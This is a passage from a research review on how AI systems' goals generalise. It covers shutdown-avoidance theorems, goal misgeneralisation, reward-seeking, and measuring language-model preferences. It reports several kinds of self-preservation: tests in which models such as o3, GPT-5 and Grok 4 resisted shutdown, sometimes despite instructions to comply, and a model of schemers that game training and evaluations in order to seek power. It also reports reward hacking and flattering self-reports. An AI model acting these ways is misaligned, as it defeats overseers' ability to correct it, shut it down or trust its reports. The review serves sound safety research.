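The counting argument still works if training is somewhat biased. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is up to k times as likely as each of the goals produced from it by a swap. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is then at least n/(n + k). With nine rooms (n = 9), this minimum is 90% when k is 1, 50% when k is 9 and 8% when k is 100. k could be very large if developers trained the agent to accept shutdown in many different situations, but might be close to 1 if its training contained nothing like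 shutdown. Thorstad accepts that a lack of experience with shutdown requests is a reasonable concern, but notes that the theorem provides no evidence about how far such requests lie outside normal training.

The conclusion is also narrower than the term "power-seeking" suggests. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that several such theorems are about avoiding shutdown or keeping options open, not gaining power. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, nobody asks the robot to shut down. Such a request could change the robot's choice, because it might be evidence that carrying on will end badly.

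### Counting states or features

The guarantee depends on how the observer describes the possible goals, even when the building and the robot are the same. If the robot can also switch the light on or off in each of the nine rooms, there are 18 revisitable states and the guarantee rises to 95%. If goals can only distinguish running from being shut down, there is only one swap and the guarantee falls to 50%.

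The same thing happens in Montezuma's Revenge. Far more game screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so if each screen can have its own reward, nearly all goals lead a capable agent out. Turner and Tadepalli also consider goals that give a fixed value to each kind of item, for an agent that can explore three more rooms. By swapping the value of a key in the first room with that of a sword elsewhere, they can guarantee only that at least half of these goals lead the agent out.

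Describing goals by features matters even more when the new situation shares features with training. Suppose the delivery robot values each parcel it delivers at 1 and each request it obeys at w. In training, staff sometimes asked it to stop, and it did so even when that meant missing a delivery, so w must be at least 1. If w is greater than 1, the observer can't swap the two values, because a robot that valued parcels more than requests would have ignored the staff. The robot's behavior in training therefore rules out many of the goals that would make it avoid shutdown.

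It doesn't rule out all of them. If staff in the new building ask the robot to shut down for good, and this would mean missing 50 deliveries after discounting, it will comply only if w is at least 50. To find out whether w is that large, the developers would have to test requests that make the robot miss many more deliveries than one.

### When the change is small

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a completely unfamiliar situation. Gunter and colleagues consider an agent that reliably shuts down in one environment and ask whether it will still do so in a slightly different one.

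The first theorem covers an agent whose rewards the observer knows. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy within ε of the best possible value shuts down within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible value shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same rewards and nearly the same results for every action.

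The theorem fails in cases that Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose the robot always ended its work in a cupboard that it could never leave. The new building has a cupboard just like it, except that the robot has a one in a thousand chance of getting out at each step. The two environments are almost identical, but the robot never shuts down permanently in the second. The theorem therefore requires that no state closely resembles shutdown unless it is shutdown.

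The second theorem covers a system with a fixed policy, such as a language model, and doesn't require the observer to know its rewards. It limits how much a small change in the environment can reduce the probability that the system eventually shuts down. The size of the change is roughly the sum of all the changes in probabilities. For a simple system with a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, the reduction is less than 110 times that size. A change of 0.001 therefore lowers the probability of eventual shutdown by less than 0.11. For a change of 0.01, the limit is 1.1, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

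Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to be useful in practice. A system that eventually shuts down may also resist or do harm first. The more capable a language model is, the better it can tell deployment from testing, which makes the two environments less similar for the purposes of the theorem. Neither this work nor Krakovna and Kramar's theorem covers the many real deployments that are partly familiar but more than slightly different.

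### Keeping running or finishing the task?

An agent that avoids shutdown may want to keep running, or it may only want to finish its task. Thorstad describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which 13 leading language models worked on a list of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time.

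Either goal would explain this, since a model can't finish the problems after it has shut down. Changing the instructions helps distinguish them. If the user says that allowing shutdown matters more than finishing the problems, a model whose goal is to do its assigned work should comply, while one whose goal is to keep running for its own sake has less reason to.

When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when they told Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

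Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, made the instructions clearer still. According to Thorstad, three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions also explained how to comply. They also complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. The second result is more informative, because the threat of replacement gives a model whose goal is to keep running a stronger reason to resist, but makes no difference to one whose only goal is to finish its task.

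These results are evidence that most of the models tested have no strong drive to keep running, though they could have a weak one that gives way to a clear instruction. The results also suggest that the models' behaviour in this unusual situation did not come from a randomly chosen goal. If it had, a sentence or two in the instructions would have been unlikely to reduce resistance from around 90% to almost nothing. The results don't test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which is about an agent with fixed rewards for states rather than one that gets its task from a user.

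The two goals also lead to different predictions outside these tests. A model that wants to finish its task may resist other interruptions, such as losing access to a file it needs, but has no reason to resist shutdown once the task is done. A model that wants to keep running may ignore the missing file and still resist shutdown after finishing the task.

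## How does training history shape which goal an agent pursues?

Training probably favours some of the goals that fit it over others. If it does so consistently, an observer who knows an agent's training history can use it to predict which goal the agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026) tried to make such predictions in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learned to reach one object in a maze and then, in most cases, trained again on a second target. Language models also go through several stages of training, so it matters whether goals from an early stage survive the later ones.

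### One target, then another

Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid containing a coloured shape. There were 12 possible targets, combining three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The agent saw an image of the maze. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the shape and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each target for 3 million steps. They then copied each of the 12 agents eight times and trained the copies for another 3 million steps, each on a different red or black target. This gave them 108 agents. They left out blue as a second colour because red and blue each take up one channel of the image, so the results for blue would have mirrored those for red.

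Each test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. With a new colour, green, and two new shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent had 100 runs with each pair.

These agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young checked whether a single score for each object could explain an agent's choices. They used the noisy-choice formula, which for two objects is

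P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

This test of consistency is demanding because an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must pick A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the data with the Elo method used to rate chess players. They then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair, and were right for 89.73% of those pairs. An observer who has seen many of an agent's choices can therefore usually predict the others by assuming stable preferences.

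### Three patterns

Shape influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross typically preferred other crosses to other red objects. "Get crosses" and "get red things" fit that training equally well, so the preference for shape is evidence against treating all training-compatible goals as equally likely. This preference probably comes from the agents' convolutional networks, a type of image-processing network that earlier studies had found to favour shape. An agent with a different kind of network might favour colour.

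Agents also still valued the features of their first target after training on a second one, even when the second lacked those features. Agents whose two targets had more distinct features between them later pursued a wider range of objects. An observer who assumed that an agent wanted only its latest target would have missed this.

Finally, agents learned less about the second target's new features when it shared a feature with the first. When both targets were crosses and the second was black, training on the second made the agent value crosses more, but it came to value black much less than it would have if the targets had shared nothing. This is probably because an agent that already seeks crosses reaches black crosses from the start, so it has little need to learn about black. The order of the two stages could therefore greatly affect an agent's final preferences.

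### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young then built a method, *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training. The agents' networks have 4.8 million adjustable numbers. The method replaces them with ten numbers, called latents, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. It works as follows:

1. Start all ten latents, w, at the same value.
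2. Calculate the value of the current target, V = φ · Sw. Here φ is a list of ones and zeros showing which features the target has, and S is a table of *saliencies*, which set how strongly training affects each feature.
3. Convert this value into the probability that the agent reaches the target, P = exp(V) / (1 + exp(V)).
4. Adjust the latents in small steps to increase P + τh(P). The term h(P) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the constant τ sets how much weight it gets. This term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
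5. If there is another stage of training, repeat steps 2 to 4 with its target, starting from the latents that the previous stage produced.
6. Use the final latents to calculate the values of any two objects, and use noisy choice to predict which one the agent will reach.

If a stage also includes a distractor, an object that earns no reward, step 3 uses the probability of reaching the target when the distractor is present.

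The adjustments in step 4 stop when V reaches 1/τ. Without distractors, the result of a whole stage of training is therefore approximately

new w = w + ( (1/τ − V) / |Sᵀφ|² ) × Sᵀφ,

where |Sᵀφ|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in Sᵀφ. In words, training looks at how far the target's value falls short of 1/τ and makes up the difference by changing the latents as little as possible. Geometrically, this is a projection onto the set of latents that give the target the required value.

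For example, suppose all features are equally salient, all latents start at zero and 1/τ is 2. Training on a red cross has to raise the target's value by 2, so red and cross gain 1 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, this target already has a value of 1 because it is a cross. Training has to add only the remaining 1, so black and cross gain 0.5 each.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
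|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Black cross | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Training on a black cross gives black a value of 1 if the agent has no earlier training, but only 0.5 if it has already trained on a red cross. Red keeps its value of 1 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. An agent trained on red crosses and then on black ones should therefore still prefer red crosses, choosing them in about 62% of the runs in which it reaches either. An agent trained in the opposite order should prefer black crosses. If the two targets share no features, as with a red cross and a black ring, all four features end up with a value of 1 in either order.

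Unequal saliencies strengthen the crowding-out effect. Suppose shapes are twice as salient as colours. Red-cross training then gives cross a value of 1.6 and red 0.4, because saliency affects both how fast a latent changes and how much it counts. A black cross therefore starts with a value of 1.6, and training on it adds 0.32 to cross and 0.08 to black. Without the earlier red-cross training, black would have gained 0.4.

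S can also link features, so that training on one changes the value of another. These links let the method reproduce the confusion between features that Brown and Young had seen in their agents' preferences.

### How good are the predictions?

To test the method, Brown and Young trained another 190 agents in mazes that could also contain a distractor, bringing the total to 298. The method uses the same 57 constants for every agent: the 55 adjustable entries of S, the starting value of the latents, and τ. They chose these constants to make the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible, and compared the results with those of simpler or altered versions of the method.

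| Version | What it changes | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Training on a feature can't affect other features | Confusion between features matters |
| Memoryless | Uses only the last stage of training | Earlier stages matter |
| Simultaneous | Ignores the order of the stages | Order matters, but only a little on average |
| Quadratic | Adds values for pairs of features but removes confusion between features | Pair values don't make up for what it removes |

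The full method had the lowest error in every test. In one, the researchers held out a quarter of the training sequences and predicted the preferences of agents trained with those sequences. In another, they fitted the constants only to agents with one stage of training and predicted those with two. In a third, they fitted the constants only to agents without distractors and predicted those with them. The last two tests are the most relevant for an observer, since developers often train new agents in ways they have not tried before.

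The simultaneous version came close to the full method, even though order clearly matters in some cases. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation in preferences, and that their method may not yet fully describe the effects of order.

The method still needs data from similar agents to estimate the 57 constants, so it would not help with the first agent of a new kind. Brown and Young tested only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. They trained each agent from a single random starting point, so they could not directly measure how much luck affects the outcome. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it can't represent a goal like "only parcels from behind green doors", in which neither parcels nor green doors have any value alone.

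### How rare can the revealing situations be?

Developers can also change which goal an agent learns by changing the situations it trains on. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate how often training must include situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy goal in order to rule out the proxy. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to different behaviour only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, called *distinguishing* levels.

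Suppose the best possible score in every maze is 1, and training stops once the mouse's average score is within 0.01 of the best. If 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training might stop without changing this behavior. In general, the proxy can survive training whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error allowed when training stops. If 90% of mazes in deployment are distinguishing and the corner-seeking mouse loses more than 0.5 in each, its average score there falls more than 0.45 below the best.

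Training can leave a proxy in place despite more distinguishing levels if pursuing it loses less reward in each one. If the mouse loses only 0.1 in each, perhaps because it visits the corner first and then finds the cheese, up to 10% of the training mazes could be distinguishing. These figures are upper limits rather than estimates of what is likely. In CoinRun, making 2% of the training levels distinguishing was enough to greatly reduce goal misgeneralisation.

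In the proposed remedy, *minimax-regret* training, a second program keeps searching for levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is highest. The agent trains on those levels instead of randomly drawn ones. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program moves the cheese away from the corner more often, so mazes that distinguish the two goals are no longer rare.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if both programs perform well. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle have no regret in any maze. If training reduces its regret to at most 0.01 even in the mazes where it does worst, its average regret can't exceed 0.01 in any mixture of mazes, including those it meets in deployment. This guarantee holds even if developers don't know what the proxy goal is.

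The second program looks for high regret because a program that looked only for low scores could choose mazes where walls surround the cheese. Every mouse scores badly in those mazes, so the mouse in training would learn nothing about whether to prefer the cheese or the corner.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of level that the second program can create, and it holds only if the reward is correct in all of them. If the second program finds levels that are only nearly the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion. When the agent can't see everything, the guarantee also has to allow for mistakes that no agent could have avoided. In grid-world experiments, current minimax-regret methods led to less goal misgeneralisation than training on random levels did. They did not always prevent it, but the more advanced methods did better.

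### Which motivations does training select?

Nobody can yet describe a large language model's training with ten latents, but the *behavioural selection model* is a rougher way to reason about which motivations that training will produce. *Physics of RL*, an essay on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, calls this model the simplest hypothesis about why a way of thinking becomes more common in training.

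The model divides an AI system into *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence the system's actions. A pattern can be as narrow as "close every bracket". A motivation is a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind highly rewarded actions, so a motivation tends to last if it causes behaviour that gets the motivation selected.

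Suppose developers train a coding agent with a reward that combines the number of tests its code passes with another AI system's score for the code. The agent's actions affect both, and the resulting reward determines which motivations still influence the agent after training. Three kinds of motivation can do equally well in this process.

| Kind of agent | Why training keeps the motivation | What it might do after training |
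|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker, which wants the reward itself | It does whatever earns the most reward | Continue to do what it expects a grader to reward |
| Schemer, which wants something in the long term, such as power | It earns reward so that training leaves its goal alone and developers deploy it | Seek power when it has an opportunity |
| Mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge | The drives add up to highly rewarded behaviour | Depends on the drives; it might act much as it did in training |

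All three agents behave the same in training, as did the robots whose goal was parcels or green doors, but one of these agents might try to take power from people.

The motivation the developers intended may earn less reward than all three. If one of the tests is wrong, an agent that wants to write correct code will fail it, while a reward-seeker will give the answer that passes. But training doesn't push every agent to the highest possible reward. Many current models probably never try some of the tricks that would have earned them more, so training never reinforces those tricks.

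How well a motivation does in training can also depend on the agent's abilities. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. It will do well as long as the only way to get that number is to pass the tests. If it learns to edit the file without changing the reward used in training, it can satisfy its motivation in a way that training doesn't reinforce.

### Choosing between motivations that fit

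When several motivations fit the evidence equally well, the behavioural selection model relies on other considerations to choose between them. These considerations work like the prior in Bayes' rule, which is the probability given to each explanation before seeing the evidence. One argument for expecting schemers is that nearly all of the many possible long-term goals would give an agent a reason to earn reward in training. Like the counting argument about shutdown, this argument assumes that training is equally likely to produce each goal.

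Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues in the opposite direction. A schemer needs extra reasoning to stop seeking reward when doing so no longer serves its long-term goal. If training never gives it a reason to stop, that reasoning goes unused and might gradually disappear, leaving an agent that simply seeks reward or something close to it. Reward-seekers also have less to work out before they act. Agents with narrower drives may act even faster, but those drives give less guidance on an unfamiliar task.

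Developers also select among models by testing them before release, for example by offering a model a high reward for doing something useless or harmful. A reward-seeker should take the offer, revealing its goal. A schemer that understands the test should refuse, since failing would reduce its chance of deployment. Such tests can therefore remove reward-seekers while leaving the most careful schemers. But schemers may also mistake a test for a real opportunity to gain power, a risk that other agents don't face.

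Training can also change an agent's beliefs instead of its goal. Suppose an agent wants to do what its developers want, but gets less reward than it could because it refuses to write code that just prints the answers that faulty tests expect. Training might make it want to print the answers, or make it believe that its developers want it to. If the developers then convince it that they don't, an agent with the false belief should stop, while one with the new goal might continue.

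A common objection to the model is that it leaves out reflection. A capable AI system might notice that its drives conflict, think about which ones it endorses, and settle on goals that training never selected directly. The model's proponents accept this and add that reflection might be the main source of an AI system's motivations. In a later clarification, they compare AI systems to people, whose motivations depend heavily on culture as well as natural selection. If AI systems share memories and communicate over long periods, their motivations may keep changing after training. The model is therefore more useful for systems that do fairly short tasks than for systems that keep learning or develop their goals over months.

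The model also mostly ignores the order in which an agent learns things. If training punishes an agent early on for a crude way of cheating, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have earned more. In Brown and Young's agents, the order of learning did matter, though on average it mattered less than which targets the agents had trained on.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

Alex Turner, who worked on the theorems about swapping rewards, has argued that trained agents do not optimise reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward arrives after the agent has acted, and the learning algorithm uses it to strengthen the computations that produced the action. This works even if the agent does not represent reward. For example, a delivery robot might develop a rule that turns it towards any green door in view, and the reward for each successful delivery would strengthen that rule.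 On this view, reward gradually shapes a collection of such rules, each applying in particular circumstances.

The CoinRun agents fit this view, since they ignored the coins that had earned them reward. *Physics of RL* also argues that even endless training need not produce a reward-seeker, because an agent could in principle memorise a good action for every situation it meets in training.

Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but it could still be likely. A language model may know a lot about how developers train models like it. If it reasons about what the grader will reward and this leads to a better answer, training will strengthen that reasoning just as it strengthens the robot's rule about green doors. *Physics of RL* reports that such reasoning has emerged without anyone intending it. Later tests gave mixed results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found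 that one model sided more with its grader as training went on, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in an open model.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to work out when reasoning about reward should spread. It sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those in which the agent reasons about reward and those in which it relies on methods specific to the task. Let p be the share of attempts that use reasoning about reward. The model resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competition between types of organism:

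rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × (average reward with such reasoning − average reward without it).

Because of the factor p, a rare way of thinking spreads slowly at first, even if it gets more reward. Suppose reasoning about reward gets 0.1 more reward per attempt, but only for the first 50 units of training, until task-specific methods catch up. An agent that starts by reasoning about reward in 1% of attempts will end up doing so in about 60%, while one that starts at 0.01% will reach only about 1.5%. A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning can therefore determine which motivation becomes dominant. The research group Geodesic explores similar "rich-get-richer" effects in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

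The full model in *Physics of RL* also lets the agent get better at both reasoning about reward and using task-specific methods. Each improves faster the more the agent uses it. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can become dominant if it starts with an advantage and the task-specific methods improve slowly. It can also become dominant without an initial advantage if the agent gets better at it quickly enough.

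Training on varied tasks can favor general strategies over task-specific tricks, because practice on one task can also help on others. Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts. If they run them all on one task, a trick that works only on that task gets as much practice as a general strategy. If they spread the attempts evenly over 100 tasks, each trick gets only 100 attempts' worth of practice. A general strategy gets 10,000 attempts' worth if its lessons carry over completely, or 1,090 if only a tenth of the benefit carries over from one task to another.

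Asking "what would the grader reward here?" is a general strategy of this kind. In the essay's simulations, reasoning about reward prevailed even when it was very rare at the start, as long as the environments were varied enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

These results assume that reasoning about reward gives the agent an advantage and carries over to new environments at least as well as other skills do. The essay acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that practice with task-specific methods never makes reasoning about reward more effective. Readers objected that the model ignores the effort of reasoning about the grader, and that such reasoning may add little for an agent that already knows how to do the task. They also argued that arithmetic is useful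 in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so training in varied environments should favour useful general skills as well as worrying ones.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework, *trait selection decomposition*. It measures the different pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test their mostly verbal arguments about motivations. The team checked the framework in experiments with different models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

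Developers already train their models on a wide range of tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on software engineering, mathematics and science, web search, professional office work and several other kinds of task. The model made over 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning.

Variety in training can thus remove one kind of unintended goal and encourage another. Moving the cheese around the maze exposes a mouse that wants the corner, because it loses reward whenever the cheese is elsewhere. But no change to the maze exposes a mouse that wants reward, because it goes to the cheese whenever that earns the most reward. Minimax-regret training cannot expose it either, since a perfect reward-seeker has no regret in any level. A reward-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse would behave differently only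 where going to the cheese does not earn the most reward, for instance after deployment, when nobody is giving out rewards and the reward-seeker can tell.

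## How well do assumed goals predict language models in new situations?

To measure a language model's preferences, researchers often give it many pairs of options and record its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". For each pair, they asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented the options in both orders so that any tendency to pick the first one would cancel out.

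They then fitted a utility function to the choices. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

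Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore carried over to a new format, but the models still only stated what they would choose and had no task to carry out.

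### How much depends on the question?

According to its fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the question presented two pieces of good news, without saying that choosing one group meant the other would die. A reader who reran the experiment found a rate of about six to one with the original wording, and 1.7 to one when each option also stated who would die. The order of the countries stayed the same. The order of two outcomes is enough to predict a simple choice between them, but predicting a gamble or a trade-off requires the sizes of the utilities, which here depended heavily on the wording.

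In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues tested six kinds of prompt and found that models' rankings of values are not stable either. For its *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, the Center for AI Safety applies the paired-choice method to models from 2026 and asks about each pair of people in four ways.

How well a model's stated values predict its choices also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once from abstract questions about which value matters more and once from the model's choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its two rankings was only about 0.2, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. When it could also answer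 "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers counted only its firm answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forced choices can make indifference look like a preference, and that apparent preference doesn't predict the model's behavior.

When the models could avoid picking a side in the dilemmas too, many of them nearly always did, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking of values as an instruction before the dilemmas. This rarely made the model's choices match the ranking better, and it made the match worse for Anthropic's Claude models.

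### From choices to actions

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Having an unwelcome answer lowered a question's Elo score by 310 points, which means a model would choose an otherwise similar question without one about 86% of the time.

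An observer who assumed that these models simply wanted to be helpful would not have expected either result. Wang and colleagues point out that training often rewards models for doing tedious tasks, so the training reward would have predicted the results poorly too. One model's preferences also only partly predict another's. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of question, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for professional tasks that the models had to start working on as agents.

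Two other studies measured a model's preferences in one setting and its behaviour in another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models compare 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the models which recipient a user should give to. They also gave the models reading questions and agentic tasks, telling them that success would earn money for a particular recipient.

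Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low when choosing between pairs of outcomes earlier. A panel of other models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each text would fund.

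| Behaviour that the preferences might predict | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Further choices between pairs of outcomes | 94% correct | Zhou and Ackerman |
| Advice on which recipient to give to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 | Slama and colleagues |
| Refusing to give such advice | Correlation of 0.57 to 0.83 | Slama and colleagues |
| Accuracy on reading questions | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, slightly worse in one, no clear difference in two | Slama and colleagues |
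| Success in agentic tasks | No detectable difference | Slama and colleagues |
| Quality of writing | Text for the preferred outcome won 51% of the time, no better than chance | Zhou and Ackerman |

The preferences predicted what the models would choose or recommend, but hardly ever how well the models would perform. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's study could have written better texts, since the ones they wrote after a direct appeal for more effort won 77% of the time. They also wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, and these won only about 40% of the time against texts written without a sponsor.

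Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Helpfulness training may make a model do its best for the user no matter who else benefits, or the preferences may be learned associations that never guide what the model does. If helpfulness suppresses the preferences, they could reappear in new situations where the instructions are ambiguous, whereas weak associations would probably still have little effect.

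Other evidence is less negative. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), models persisted longer in an agentic task for some recipients of the resulting donation than for others. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they liked with where they went in a virtual environment and which topics they chose to discuss. Stated preferences and choices matched reliably overall, but much better for some models than others, and small changes to the set-up altered the responses. Slama and colleagues' experiment could also have missed small effects in agentic tasks.

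Even an agent with the assumed goal may not use all its abilities to pursue it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks, comparing each model's performance with what its separately tested abilities allow. Most of the models fell short, so a prediction based on the right goal and accurate ability scores would have overestimated their performance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that an agent handled changes to its environment that left the task equally difficult, but was sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

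### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Instead of inferring a model's behaviour from assumed goals, an observer could ask the model what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such forecasts for nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. It used nine evaluations of behaviours such as bias, cheating and lying under pressure. In one evaluation, the model forecast how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of many academic subjects when a user objected. The table shows how well different sources predicted which conditions would produce more of the behaviour.

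| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given the exact questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
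| The model's actual behaviour in newly written, similar scenarios | 0.14 |
| The average behaviour of the other models on the same test | 0.53 |

The models' forecasts seem to reflect some knowledge of how AI assistants behave, but little of how each model differs from other assistants. Asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, mainly made its answers more flattering, and lowered forecasts of harmful behaviours by 15 percentage points. The largest models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

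The result for similar scenarios is a reason for caution about inferring goals from tests. Those scenarios came from the same descriptions as the real ones, and the researchers observed the model's behaviour instead of relying on its own account. Even so, its behaviour in one set did little to predict its behaviour in the other. The main exception was a test of harmful behaviour by agents, where the correlation was 0.56.

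The best predictor used no information about the individual model, but it works only where models behave alike. Its predictions correlated with actual behaviour at 0.89 for cheating on tasks, but at −0.09 in one of two tests of whether agents break the policies they should follow. In those policy tests, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. An accurate account of a particular model's goals would be most useful in such cases, but the models' own forecasts of their behaviour did not provide one. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some of its forecasts, but also changed the behaviour it was forecasting.

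### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Like the reward-seeking and cheese-seeking mice, a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that pursues what its developers intend can behave the same way in every ordinary test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what the model believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

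In the simplest version, the model can build a list in Python with either a loop or a more compact form called a comprehension. The researchers trained one copy of the model on invented articles, memos and other documents in which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

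| What determines the model's choice | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Comprehensions | Loops |
| The users' wishes | Loops | Comprehensions |
| A habit of writing comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions |

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate when the grader rewards loops).

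A positive gap means the model follows the grader over users, a negative gap means the reverse, and a pure habit gives a gap of zero. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted each rate R to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts about the same as one from 90% to 93%, so a model that already writes comprehensions most of the time can still show a clear effect.

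If a model that cares about users were taught only that graders reward comprehensions, it might reason that users probably like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of reasoning in early trials, where a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must agree. Teaching the model that graders and users have opposite preferences blocks this reasoning.

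The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't simply imitate an example. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents, split evenly between the two parties. Højmark and colleagues used training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might treat such odd claims as false or as part of a test.

#### Checking the method

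Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known goals by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. One version tried to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But in three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The team attributes this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

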